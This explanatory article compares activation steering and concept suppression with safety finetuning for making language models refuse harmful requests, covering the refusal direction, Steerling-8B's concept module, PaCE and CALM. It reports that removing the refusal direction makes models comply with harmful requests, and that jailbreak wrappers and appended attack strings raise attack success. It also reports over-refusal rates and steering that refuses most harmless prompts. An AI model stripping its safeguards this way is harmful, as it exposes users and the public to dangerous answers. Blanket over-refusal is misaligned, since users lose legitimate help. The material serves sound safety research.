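# Concept suppression and activation steering compared with finetuning for refusing harmful requests

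## What is the difference between steering a model's activations and finetuning it to refuse?

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn to write from huge collections of text that include instructions for making weapons, running frauds and much else that developers do not want the models to repeat. Developers usually address this with safety finetuning, which means training the model further on examples or preferences that favour refusing harmful requests. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it turns input into output.

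Activation steering changes the intermediate results a model computes while it writes, but leaves its weights unchanged. One form, concept suppression, weakens the contribution of a chosen concept, such as explosives. Another, response steering, imposes the internal pattern of a desired response, such as a refusal. Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that using both cut harmful answers from the company's Steerling-8B model from 80% to 29%, with no finetuning.

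### How a model produces text

A model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most open models. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier tokens to the list, and then a small neural network adds the result of its own calculation. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation, or hidden state, and is usually thousands of numbers long. Since each layer adds to the list instead of replacing it, a change at one layer carries forward into later ones.

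After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into logits, one score for every token in its vocabulary, and turns these into probabilities. It picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It generates refusals the same way as any other text, and refuses when "I cannot" scores higher than "Sure, here is". Finetuning and steering both work by changing those scores.

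### How safety finetuning teaches refusal

A base model has learned only to predict text, so it may treat an instruction as a passage to continue. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introductory guide, explains that a base model reproduces the patterns in its training data, including toxic ones. A chat model is a base model trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, usually with some safety training.

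Training a model to refuse normally starts with supervised finetuning. Developers collect requests, pair each with a good response, and adjust the weights to make the tokens of that response more likely. For a harmful request, the good response is a refusal.

Preference training follows. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare the model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict their choices, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the original model's weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the reward model and trains directly on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

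*Index SLM Technical Report* (2026), which documents the training of a small language model, compares two ways to produce those pairs for safety training. In the first, a person writes a refusal, which becomes the preferred answer, and the model's existing answer becomes the rejected one. In the second, the model is instructed to refuse, and the refusal it writes becomes the preferred answer. The developers chose the second method and built over 100,000 pairs in all, covering safety, writing and instruction following.

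Finetuning does not guarantee that a model will refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an official chat release, complied with about 70% of a benchmark of harmful requests. Later training can also weaken refusal, because the same weights produce all of the model's responses and training on one subject can change its behavior on another. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) reports that preference training on general chat data lowered the refusal rate on harmful prompts by 6.8 to 9.1 percentage points on average, depending on the text used at the end of pretraining.

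### Adding and removing a direction

Steering treats an activation as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a concept as a direction in that space. This assumption holds only approximately. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) defend the weaker claim that such directions are common and stable enough that intervening along them has predictable effects.

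Write h for an activation and v for a direction. Steering by addition replaces h with

h' = h + αv

where α is a number that sets the strength. If h = (3, 4), v = (0, 1) and α = 2, the new activation is (3, 6).

Removal takes out whatever part of the activation lies along a direction r, where r has length 1:

h' = h − (h·r)r

The product h·r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, which measures how much of r the activation contains. For h = (3, 4) and r = (0, 1), the product is 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4, and subtracting 4 × (0, 1) from h leaves (3, 0). In a real model, the direction rarely lines up with a single entry of the list. With r = (0.8, 0.6), the product is 4.8 and the subtraction leaves (−0.84, 1.12), which changes both entries and has no component along r.

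Addition shifts every activation by the same amount, whatever the request is about, so developers who use it to push a model towards refusal often make it conditional on signs of a harmful request. Removal subtracts some or all of an activation's component along r, so it doesn't change an activation that has no such component. Concept suppression uses full or partial removal, and can therefore in principle leave unrelated text unaffected.

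The direction usually comes from a difference of means. Researchers run the model on two sets of prompts that differ in the property of interest, average the activations over each set at a given layer, and subtract one average from the other. Suppose the average is (2, 5) over harmful requests and (2, 1) over harmless ones. The difference is (0, 4), and dividing it by its length gives r = (0, 1), as in the first example.

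The method picks up any systematic difference between the two sets of prompts, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts are also longer, or mostly about chemistry, the direction will partly reflect length or topic. The direction can also depend on how the prompts are sorted. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on steering towards refusal, describes sorting prompts by whether the model refused them. Sorting them by whether the request was harmful can give a different direction.

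### The refusal direction

Much of the later work builds on *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues found a single direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They found it by comparing each model's mean activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Removing the direction disabled refusal, and adding it at one layer made the models refuse ordinary requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

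Some of the 13 models had learned to refuse from supervised finetuning and others from preference training, and the result held for both. Finetuning had evidently left something compact inside the models that steering could use. Steering has less to use in a base model. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier evidence that base models already refuse to some extent, but describes the mechanism there as much weaker.

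Researchers are less certain about what the direction represents than about its effects. In a post that preceded the paper, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, the researchers made no claim about its meaning but said it might represent "harm" or "danger". Later work supports this caution. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, summarises experiments by Zhao and colleagues (2025) that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. This means a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

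More than one direction can control refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) found cones of up to five dimensions in which every direction controls refusal. Joad and colleagues extracted 11 directions from different kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, unqualified advice and requests too vague to answer. The typical cosine similarity between them was 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Yet adding any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the wording. One direction may therefore be enough to make a model refuse, but it is a poor description of how the model arrives at a refusal.

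### Counting harmful answers and needless refusals

The standard measure of safety in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful prompts that draw a harmful response. The method used to identify harmful responses is called the judge, and it may be a language model, a trained classifier or a simple word-matching rule. Arditi and colleagues used both a list of phrases that mark a refusal, such as "I'm sorry", and Llama Guard 2, a Meta classifier that labels responses safe or unsafe. Matching phrases takes little compute, but it doesn't show whether the rest of the response is harmful, or even coherent.

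ASR depends on the prompts as much as on the judge. A jailbreak is a harmful request that someone has reworded, or wrapped in something like a story or a role, so that the model answers it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) reports that the chat model Apertus-v1.5-8B had an ASR of 1.8% on harmful requests adapted to local cultures, and 24.6% on requests of that kind with jailbreak wrappers. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published rankings by ASR compare unlike things because the prompts and judges differ.

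Even with identical prompts and a perfect judge, ASR doesn't measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. A model that refuses everything is useless, yet it scores 0%, the best possible ASR. Neuwinger and colleagues measured both ASR and over-refusal, using translated versions of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a public test set, and harmless requests with closely matching wording. The last row below is hypothetical.

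| Model | ASR, translated requests | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B-IT | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct | 13.7% | 4.6% |
| A model that refuses everything | 0% | 100% |

Qwen and GPT-OSS have the same attack success rate (ASR), but GPT-OSS refuses harmless requests about nine times as often. The over-refusal figures are probably somewhat too high, since human raters agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, but that would not explain so large a gap between two models given the same prompts.

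Steering can easily produce a low attack success rate (ASR) by making a model refuse too much, since anyone can increase its strength. Joad and colleagues added their 11 directions to Gemma-2-9B and tested it on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. At the strength they report, the model refused 92 to 100% of the harmful prompts and 93 to 100% of the harmless ones. Its ASR would look excellent because ASR doesn't measure refusals of harmless prompts. Even stronger steering can turn the output into gibberish, which also counts as a harmless response. Any claim that either method beats the other therefore needs to report over-refusal and some test of general ability alongside ASR.

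### What each approach needs, and how to undo it

Finetuning requires example responses, often thousands, and hardware that can compute how each weight should change. Most of this work happens before the model is deployed. Afterwards, the model runs as fast as it did before, and any copy of its weights includes the refusal behavior.

A difference of means requires two sets of prompts but no written refusals, and the sets can be small. Joad and colleagues used 32 prompts per set. More data does not necessarily help steering. In *When Do Model Internals Help?*, Guan, Chen and Pan (2026) gave DPO and three steering methods more examples. DPO kept improving, while two of the steering methods gained little.

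Some steering methods take more preparation because they first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, so that developers can pick out the features they want to change. In their literature review, Ostermann and colleagues rate steering by differences as needing little data and computation, and dictionary methods as needing a lot of both.

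Steering also requires access to the activations during generation. Developers and anyone running an open model have this access, but customers who only send text to a company's server do not. Steering also adds computation at every token. For a single direction, the addition is small compared with the many millions of multiplications in an ordinary layer. Adding a direction takes one multiplication and one addition per entry of the activation, and removing one takes about twice that. Methods that compute a new steering vector from each activation, as AlphaSteer does with a learned matrix, require more computation.

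An operator can switch steering off and have the original model back at the next token, or change the steering strength from one request to the next. Finetuning has no off switch, though a developer who kept the old weights can restore them, losing whatever else the model learned from finetuning. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a middle option that trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones frozen, so developers can remove the additional weights later.

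Later finetuning on harmless data can also unintentionally weaken a model's trained refusals, as Guan and colleagues found for refusals trained with DPO. Neither approach offers much protection against someone who has the weights and wants harmful answers, because they can run the model without the steering and can train the refusals away.

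## How does a model built from named concepts let one of them be suppressed?

Suppressing a concept in an ordinary model requires first finding a direction for it, but Steerling-8B has directions built in. Guide Labs trained it to express its final activation largely as a sum of concepts, about a quarter of which have English names. The technical report *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, August 2026) describes the design and its tests.

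Unlike the models described so far, Steerling-8B is also a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens within a passage instead of always predicting the next one. To generate text, it starts with a block of 64 blank, or masked, positions. It fills in the position where its prediction is most confident, repeats this until the block is full, and then starts another block. It still computes an activation at every position and converts it into logits, so steering uses the same arithmetic.

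### The concept module

The concept module sits between the last layer and the output matrix, which converts the final activation into logits. It contains known concepts, which Guide Labs named and described before training, and unknown concepts (also called discovered concepts), which the model forms during training and which start without names. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), which announced the model's release in February, gives about 33,000 known and 100,000 unknown concepts, and the technical report gives the exact figures as 33,732 and 101,196.

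Each concept has an embedding, a learned list of 4,096 numbers that serves as its direction. At every token position, two small networks read the activation h and assign each concept an intensity between 0 and 1. The module then writes the activation as

h = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

where kᵢ and Kᵢ are the intensity and embedding of known concept i, and uⱼ and Uⱼ are those of unknown concept j. The residual ε is whatever remains of h after subtracting both sums. In the released model, only the 32 most intense known concepts and the 128 most intense unknown ones enter the sums at each position.

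To get the logit for a token y, the model multiplies the activation by W_y, the row of the output matrix that belongs to y. This step is linear, so the logit splits into the same parts:

logit(y) = Σ kᵢ(Kᵢ·W_y) + Σ uⱼ(Uⱼ·W_y) + ε·W_y

Suppose the concept of explosives has an intensity of 0.9, and the product of its embedding with the row for "fuse" is 2.0. The concept then adds 0.9 × 2.0 = 1.8 to the logit of "fuse". If the other known concepts add 0.4, the unknown concepts 0.7 and the residual 0.3, the logit is 3.2. Setting the intensity of explosives to zero lowers the logit to 1.4.

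This works only if the residual ε keeps its old value. Since ε is defined as the difference between h and the sum of the concept terms, recalculating it after the edit would restore the missing 1.8. This definition also means that the unedited terms and ε add up to the original activation, so outside training the module has no effect on the output until someone edits one of its terms.

A model could in principle leave all its information in the residual. To discourage this, Guide Labs randomly blanked out 10% of the residual during the main training run and 30% later, and trained the unknown concepts to reproduce whatever the known ones missed.

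### Where the names come from

To train the known concepts, Guide Labs needed text labeled with concepts, so it used an automated system called Atlas to label the training data. A language model first wrote tags for 44 million short passages. Atlas grouped the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters, discarded incoherent clusters, had a language model name the rest, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller model then used the final list of concepts to label all 11 billion passages in the training data.

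These labels mark which concepts appear in a passage, but not which tokens express them. The training objective therefore asks only that a concept show up somewhere in the passage. It combines the intensities k₁, k₂ and so on at the masked positions into one probability:

P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Three positions with intensities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give P = 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.75. A single position with an intensity near 1 brings P close to 1.

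The labels fit their passages fairly loosely. A language model rated the relevance of the smaller model's labels to their passages at an average of 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means moderately present. The names did better in a small test with people. Madsen and colleagues showed annotators the words most typical of a concept and asked them to rate possible names, without telling them who or what had written each one. Across 34 concepts, the Atlas names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other annotators averaged 3.50.

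An operator can suppress by name only the concepts on the list. About 33,606 of the labels describe subject matter, and only 8 belong to a separate group for categories relevant to alignment. To block harmful answers, an operator will therefore mostly have to suppress subjects, such as explosives, which also come up in harmless text about mining or military history.

### Finding the concepts behind a passage

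The logit equation also gives a way to rank the concepts that contributed to an output. For each token the model actually wrote, the operator multiplies the concept's intensity at that position by the product of its embedding and the token's row in the output matrix. Adding up the results over a passage gives the concept's total contribution:

Γ = Σ kₜ(K·W_yₜ)

where t runs over the positions in the passage and yₜ is the token at position t. Suppose a concept has intensities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 at three positions, and its products with the three tokens are 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0. Its contributions are 1.8, 0.5 and −0.1, for a total of 2.2. Repeating the calculation for every concept and sorting the totals produces a list of candidates for suppression.

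A high total doesn't prove that the concept changed the model's choice of words. Probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so a concept that added 1.8 to every token, including "fuse", would rank high without affecting the output. The ranking also covers only the last step of the calculation. A concept may have influenced earlier layers in ways that are counted under another concept or in the residual.

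### Suppressing a concept

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) illustrates suppression with a message from a tenant whose landlord will not return a deposit. Without steering, the model continues the message with advice about legal action, lawyers and mediation. The aim is to stop it from writing about landlord and tenant law. Nguyen describes removing that concept's contribution inside the module, which amounts to setting the concept's intensity to zero.

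Madsen and colleagues describe a different procedure, which changes the activation and then the logits. It begins by scaling the concept's embedding to length 1, which gives a direction e, and choosing a strength for that concept:

γ = τ / max(e·W_y)

The maximum is over all tokens in the vocabulary, and τ is a target shared by all concepts. The strength must be adjusted for each concept because the same strength would move the logits further for some concepts than for others. With τ = 4, a concept whose largest product with any token is 0.8 gets a strength of 5, and one whose largest product is 0.2 gets a strength of 20. In both cases, the logit of the token with the largest product moves by 4.

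Next comes the injection. At every masked position, and in every layer from a chosen one onwards, the procedure replaces h with

h' = h − γe

The changes accumulate as the activation passes through the layers. The calibration is for a single push acting directly on the output, so the total shift may be larger or smaller than τ.

The last step lowers the logits of words associated with the concept. Write a(v) = e·W_v for the alignment between the concept and token v. The obvious method is to subtract s·a(v) from each logit, where s is another strength setting. But some tokens have negative alignment, and subtracting a negative number raises their logits. For a concept about academic and commercial publishing, this promoted unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". Madsen and colleagues therefore subtract only positive alignments:

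logit'(v) = logit(v) − s·max(0, a(v))

The function max(0, a), known as ReLU, leaves positive values unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The table shows its effect on three tokens when s = 2. The percentages are the probabilities the tokens would have if these three were the whole vocabulary.

| Token | Alignment | Original logit | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
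| A | 0.8 | 2.0 (63%) | 0.4 (12%) | 0.4 (25%) |
| B | −0.6 | 1.0 (23%) | 2.2 (74%) | 1.0 (46%) |
| C | 0 | 0.5 (14%) | 0.5 (14%) | 0.5 (28%) |

The gate keeps the logits of B and C unchanged, so the two tokens share the probability taken from A. Without it, B becomes by far the most likely token merely because its row in the output matrix points away from the concept.

The injection has no gate, and moving the final activation along −e also raises the logits of tokens negatively aligned with e, so the procedure as a whole can still promote some unrelated words.

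Unlike setting an intensity to zero, this procedure can affect text unrelated to the concept, because the injection and the logit penalty have a fixed size and apply at every masked position. For example, a model with explosives suppressed this way would also be less likely to write "fuse" in instructions for rewiring a plug.

### How well steering works

Guide Labs' general tests measure how well steering adds a concept. In the February test, Nguyen steered the model towards each of 100 concepts on 20 prompts. A language model rated the 2,000 outputs on how clearly they expressed the concept and how well they read. The average concept rating rose from 0.015 without steering to 0.783 with it, while the average quality rating fell 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371.

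For the August report, Madsen and colleagues used 72 randomly chosen concepts, a fixed prompt and outputs of 128 tokens. They tested the model after pretraining, its main training run, and again after mid-training, a shorter run meant to repair weaknesses found in the first. They also tried prompting, by putting the concept's name and description before the text. A language model gave both ratings on a scale from 0 to 2. The harmonic mean of the two averages is low if either average is low.

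| Model and method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, no steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Pretrained, prompting | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Pretrained, steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Mid-trained, steering | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

In the pretrained model, steering brought out the concept more strongly than prompting did, but it reduced text quality by 12% relative to the unsteered model and 39% relative to the prompted one. Madsen and colleagues also found that about a third of the less frequent concepts never activated, however strong the injection, and that their intensities stayed near zero throughout the output. They attribute both problems to the model never having encountered an injected concept during pretraining.

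Mid-training therefore included four short steering phases, each using about 400 million tokens of text with concept labels on individual tokens. Guide Labs injected a concept at the positions that expressed it, and used two objectives to train the model to respond. One raised the concept's intensity at those positions, and the other made words typical of the concept more likely.

The steering phases were not the main source of the gains in the table. In a smaller experiment, Madsen and colleagues continued training the pretrained model for 10 billion tokens, once with the steering phases and once without. The concept rating rose from 1.072 to 1.208 with ordinary training and to only 1.244 with the steering phases. The phases helped more with quality, which was 0.989 without them and 1.139 with them. Scores on standard benchmarks hardly changed.

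Averages can also make steering look more reliable than it is. If half the outputs scored 2 for concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every output had failed. Calculating the harmonic mean for each output before averaging avoids this. On that measure, the model improved from 0.843 to 0.963, compared with 1.020 to 1.148 in the table. Madsen and colleagues did not publish a new count of the concepts that fail to activate.

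That failure matters for safety because many harmful subjects are rare in ordinary text. The ranking depends on a concept's intensity, although the penalty on logits doesn't. If a rare concept also failed to activate on text about it, an operator might not discover that it needed suppressing, even though they could still suppress it.

None of these ratings shows how reliably suppression removes a concept. The steering phases only added concepts. An intensity cannot fall below zero, so a negative injection can push the activation further than removing a concept would. Madsen and colleagues hold that an edit to a concept is valid only if it stays within the range seen in training. Setting an intensity to zero meets that condition more clearly than their suppression procedure does. Guide Labs' test on harmful requests comes closer to measuring suppression, although it combined suppression with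 response steering.

### Is this more faithful than steering an ordinary model?

Guide Labs argues that directions found after training are unreliable, because a model may contain information it never uses and separate attempts to extract features can produce different ones. In Steerling-8B, the concept embeddings are instead part of the model. Guide Labs' *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes the concept module as a bottleneck that "forces every prediction" through human-interpretable concepts.

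The equations support a narrower claim, that an operator who changes one intensity and leaves the other terms alone can predict the immediate change in every logit exactly. The prediction is exact because the residual makes the terms add up to the logit whatever the concepts are, so randomly chosen directions with a residual would work just as well. The stronger claim depends on how much of each logit the concepts account for, and on whether their names describe what they contain.

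Madsen and colleagues measure the share carried by concepts as

share = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

where each term is a contribution to a logit, without its sign. The average share was 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after finetuning on instructions. Those figures count known and unknown concepts together. Contributions of 1 from known concepts, 8 from unknown concepts and 1 from the residual would give a share of 0.9, even though the named concepts supplied only a tenth.

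Ignoring the signs can also hide cancellation. With concept contributions of 5 and −5 and a residual of 1, the concepts' share is 0.91, but they cancel out and the logit equals the residual. These examples may be far from typical, but the published averages do not rule them out.

The unknown concepts are a particular problem for suppression. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them after training by looking at which vocabulary tokens their embeddings favour. If one of them also represents bomb-making, setting the named concept of explosives to zero leaves the unknown one in place. The procedure in the August report is less exposed to this problem because it lowers the logits of associated words whichever concept raised them, but words that the penalty doesn't cover could still get through.

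Guide Labs tried to limit this overlap by penalizing statistical dependence between the known and unknown parts during training. This dependence fell from 1.907 to 1.546 during mid-training, then rose to 2.863 after finetuning on instructions, so the version of the model best suited to answering requests has the most overlap. Madsen and colleagues suggest that concepts may be harder to predict in conversations than in ordinary text, but they have not established the cause.

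A smaller model trained without the residual scored about 31% on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense reasoning, compared with 36% for the same model with it. But Guide Labs found that removing the residual from the finished 8B model had only a small effect on several benchmarks, so the residual seems to matter more for training the model than for running it.

How well the names fit is less certain. A concept called "sports" might also carry information about gender, so suppressing it could change what the model writes about gender too. For the instruction-finetuned model, a language model judge rated the match between the names and the tokens their concepts favour most at 3.81 out of 5. Guide Labs also reports an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts, meaning text that contains a concept usually scores higher than text without it. Since each concept is absent from nearly all text, even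 a detector this good can raise many false alarms.

A forum post about the release, also titled *Steerling-8B*, argues that a model trained to match concept labels could appear interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The logit equation partly answers this objection, because editing a concept does change the output, but it doesn't show that the 32 layers below the module reason with the same concepts. Madsen and colleagues accept this limit and say they do not claim that people can understand the whole model.

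### What the built-in concepts cost

Developers cannot add this module to an existing model and expect the same results. Guide Labs built the concepts in from the start, and pretraining took 320 A100 graphics processors about 21 days. The model is also weaker than many others of similar size. In the comparison by Madsen and colleagues, its base version averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, ahead of LLaMA2 7B (48.2%) and DeepSeek 7B (49.3%) but behind LLaMA3 8B (60.0%) and OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). Its average was about 11% below the mean of the six models in the comparison.

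The gap was wider after finetuning on instructions. Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6% on six benchmarks, 26% lower than the 45.4% mean for five similar models.

The model's weaker results may have causes other than the concept module. The other base models were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that they used too little mathematics and code in pretraining and hid too many tokens late in the run. When they trained much smaller models with and without the module, it only slightly changed how performance improved with computing power. They did not train an 8B version without the module, so any loss in performance it causes at that size is still an estimate.

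## How are harmful concepts found and suppressed in an ordinary model?

Steerling-8B comes with a list of named concepts, but an ordinary model has only its activations, each made up of thousands of unlabeled numbers. Researchers once looked for a single artificial neuron for each concept, such as one for cats. They soon gave up because concepts seemed to be spread over combinations of neurons, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*. To suppress a concept in such a model, researchers therefore build a dictionary of concept directions from its activations, decide which concepts are harmful, and estimate how much of each harmful concept an activation contains.

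### Why overlapping concepts cause trouble

Estimating the amount is difficult because concept directions overlap. Suppose explosives have the direction d₁ = (1, 0) and mining has the direction d₂ = (0.6, 0.8). Both have length 1, and their cosine similarity is 0.6. An activation with two units of explosives and one of mining is

h = 2d₁ + d₂ = (2.6, 0.8)

Orthogonal removal, h' = h − (h·r)r, removes everything in h that lies along the direction r. Here h·d₁ is 2.6, so removing d₁ leaves (0, 0.8). Explosives contributed 2 of those 2.6 units and mining contributed the other 0.6, so the removal also erases part of the mining concept. An activation about mining alone would lose the same part, changing from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 0.8).

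Oblique removal first splits the activation into its concepts and then subtracts only the harmful share. Subtracting 2d₁ from h leaves (0.6, 0.8), which is exactly the direction for mining. The method requires a dictionary of benign concepts as well as harmful ones. Without d₂, there would be no way to tell that 0.6 of the 2.6 units came from another concept.

The right amount to subtract varies from one activation to the next, so subtracting a fixed amount cannot replace orthogonal removal. For example, subtracting 2d₁ from the activation about mining alone would give (−1.4, 0.8), which is further from mining than the result of orthogonal removal.

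### PaCE: splitting an activation into words

In *PaCE*, Luo, Ding and colleagues (2024) built a dictionary for the chat versions of Meta's LLaMA2. They took the 40,000 most frequent words in the Brown Corpus, a collection of American English texts, and had GPT-4 write roughly 30 short scenarios illustrating each one. They then ran the model on each scenario and recorded its activation at the last token.

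Luo and colleagues found a direction for each word separately at each of 19 layers. They subtracted the model's activations on scenarios for other words from its activations on scenarios for that word, then scaled each difference to length 1. The word's direction is the first principal component of these differences, the line along which they vary most.

GPT-4 also classed each word as benign or undesirable for the task and scored it. For the safety tests, Luo and colleagues suppressed the 50 words that scored as most undesirable. GPT-4 scores the words before the model receives any request, so the scores can't reflect how a word is used in a particular conversation.

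When a request arrives, PaCE writes the activation as a sum of dictionary entries plus a residual:

h = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + r

where vᵢ is the direction of word i, cᵢ is its coefficient and r is whatever the dictionary fails to explain. In the experiments, the dictionary contained 10,000 words, but an activation in the larger of the two LLaMA2 models has only 5,120 entries. With more directions than dimensions, infinitely many sets of coefficients describe the same activation equally well. PaCE chooses among them by minimising

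½‖h − Σcᵢvᵢ‖² + α(τΣ|cᵢ| + ½(1 − τ)Σcᵢ²)

The first part measures how badly the words reconstruct the activation, and the second penalises large coefficients, with α setting the size of the penalty. Luo and colleagues set τ to 0.95, so the sum of absolute values dominates the penalty and makes most coefficients exactly zero. This is called sparse coding because it describes each activation with only a few words.

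If the earlier example also has a third direction, d₃ = (0, 1), for machinery, the activation (2.6, 0.8) can be described as either 2d₁ + d₂ or 2.6d₁ + 0.8d₃. Removing explosives from the second description leaves (0, 0.8), the same result as orthogonal removal, while removing it from the first leaves mining intact. The absolute coefficients sum to 3 in the first description and 3.4 in the second, so a penalty on that sum selects the first. Sparse coding assumes that the description with the smallest sum is the true one, which is correct here only because the example assumed that the activation was about mining.

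The last step sets the coefficients of undesirable words to zero and adds everything else back together:

h' = h − Σcᵢvᵢ, summed over the undesirable words

PaCE keeps the residual because it may contain grammar and other information that the dictionary lacks. To save time, PaCE calculates the coefficients for the first token of the response and reuses them for the rest. It can therefore adapt to each request, but not to a response that becomes harmful partway through.

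Luo and colleagues tested PaCE on jailbreaks from SafeEdit, a public benchmark, using only prompts that had drawn unsafe responses from the original model. SafeEdit's classifier scores the responses, and higher scores mean safer responses. They also tested PaCE on attacks from AdvBench, which append an optimised string of characters to a harmful request, and on general knowledge questions from MMLU. The table gives results for LLaMA2-13B-Chat and includes only physical harm from SafeEdit's nine categories.

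| Method | SafeEdit, physical harm | AdvBench | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 13.6% | 18.0% | 54.9% |
| Prompt listing concepts to avoid | 78.0% | 93.9% | 52.1% |
| Subtracting a fixed amount of "harmful" | 47.4% | 95.3% | 51.6% |
| Orthogonal removal of "harmful" | 51.4% | 96.7% | 52.9% |
| PaCE | 99.3% | 99.2% | 54.1% |

PaCE scored highest in all nine SafeEdit categories on this model. On the smaller LLaMA2-7B-Chat, other methods did better in three categories, and PaCE lowered the MMLU score from 43.4% to 37.1%. PaCE's advantage was much smaller on AdvBench, where using a single direction worked almost as well. Luo and colleagues suggest that stories and role-play mix harmful and harmless concepts more thoroughly than appended strings do.

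PaCE differed from the other two steering methods in two ways, because it removed concepts obliquely and removed 50 of them, while the others each used one direction. In a separate test on the 7B model, splitting activations into 10,000 words but removing only "harmful" gave an average safety score of 57.6%. Removing ten undesirable words raised it to 65.1%, and removing 50 raised it to 76.5%. Much of PaCE's advantage may therefore come from the number of concepts it removes. Luo and colleagues argue that being able to remove so many is a benefit of decomposition, because removing 50 overlapping directions with the simpler methods would badly distort the activation.

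The label "harmful" is also a poor guide to what an edit will do. Subtracting PaCE's "harmful" direction made LLaMA2 safer. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction by comparing harmful with harmless instructions, so it might equally be labelled "harmful", yet removing it made models comply with harmful requests. This may be because PaCE's direction reflects harmful content, while the refusal direction reflects the recognition of harm that triggers a refusal. Suppressing a model's ability to recognise harm could make it more dangerous, so developers have to test which kind of direction they have found.

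### CALM: separating concepts before removing them

*Keep CALM and Avoid Harmful Content* (Belo, Soares and Guimaraes, 2025) deals with overlap by changing the coordinates used to represent the model's activations. CALM works on the activation after the last layer, where Steerling-8B also has its concept module. The method aims to make the model's output less harmful rather than to make the model refuse.

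Belo and colleagues started with 4,000 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful and a harmless answer, and added ordinary answers to everyday requests. They averaged the activations over each answer's tokens to represent the answer as one point.

CALM next whitens the space, shifting and stretching it so that every coordinate has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 across the sample, and no two coordinates are correlated. It then removes the direction of the average ordinary answer, which mainly reflects features common to all text. In what remains, a standard matrix method called singular value decomposition finds the K strongest directions among the harmful answers and the K strongest among the harmless ones. Finally, CALM applies a rotation that lines these directions up with the first 2K axes as closely as possible.

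CALM can now suppress the harmful concepts by setting K coordinates to zero. It then reverses the rotation and whitening so that the model can use the result:

h' = W⁻¹Q⁻¹PQW(h − μ) + μ

Here μ is the average activation, W is the whitening, Q is the rotation, and P sets the harmful coordinates to zero. The operation runs at every token. For an activation with 4,096 entries, one matrix multiplication takes about 17 million multiplications, compared with the billions needed to run the model.

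In favourable conditions, whitening achieves the same result as oblique removal. Suppose explosives and mining vary independently across the sample, each with an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Whitening and rotation together can then amount to

(x, y) → (x − 0.75y, 1.25y)

This maps d₁ to (1, 0) and d₂ to (0, 1), which are perpendicular. The activation (2.6, 0.8) becomes (2, 1). Setting the first coordinate to zero gives (0, 1), and reversing the transformation gives (0.6, 0.8), so the mining component is unchanged.

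Concepts in real text are rarely independent. For example, text about explosives often also mentions weapons and violence. Whitening does not make the directions of correlated concepts perpendicular, and Belo and colleagues leave overlapping concepts to future work.

CALM was tested on versions of Llama 3, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, including some from which others had removed the refusal direction. Much of the evaluation uses perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. A perplexity of 4 is roughly equivalent to choosing among four equally likely tokens at each step. A successful edit should raise the perplexity of harmful answers and barely change that of harmless ones.

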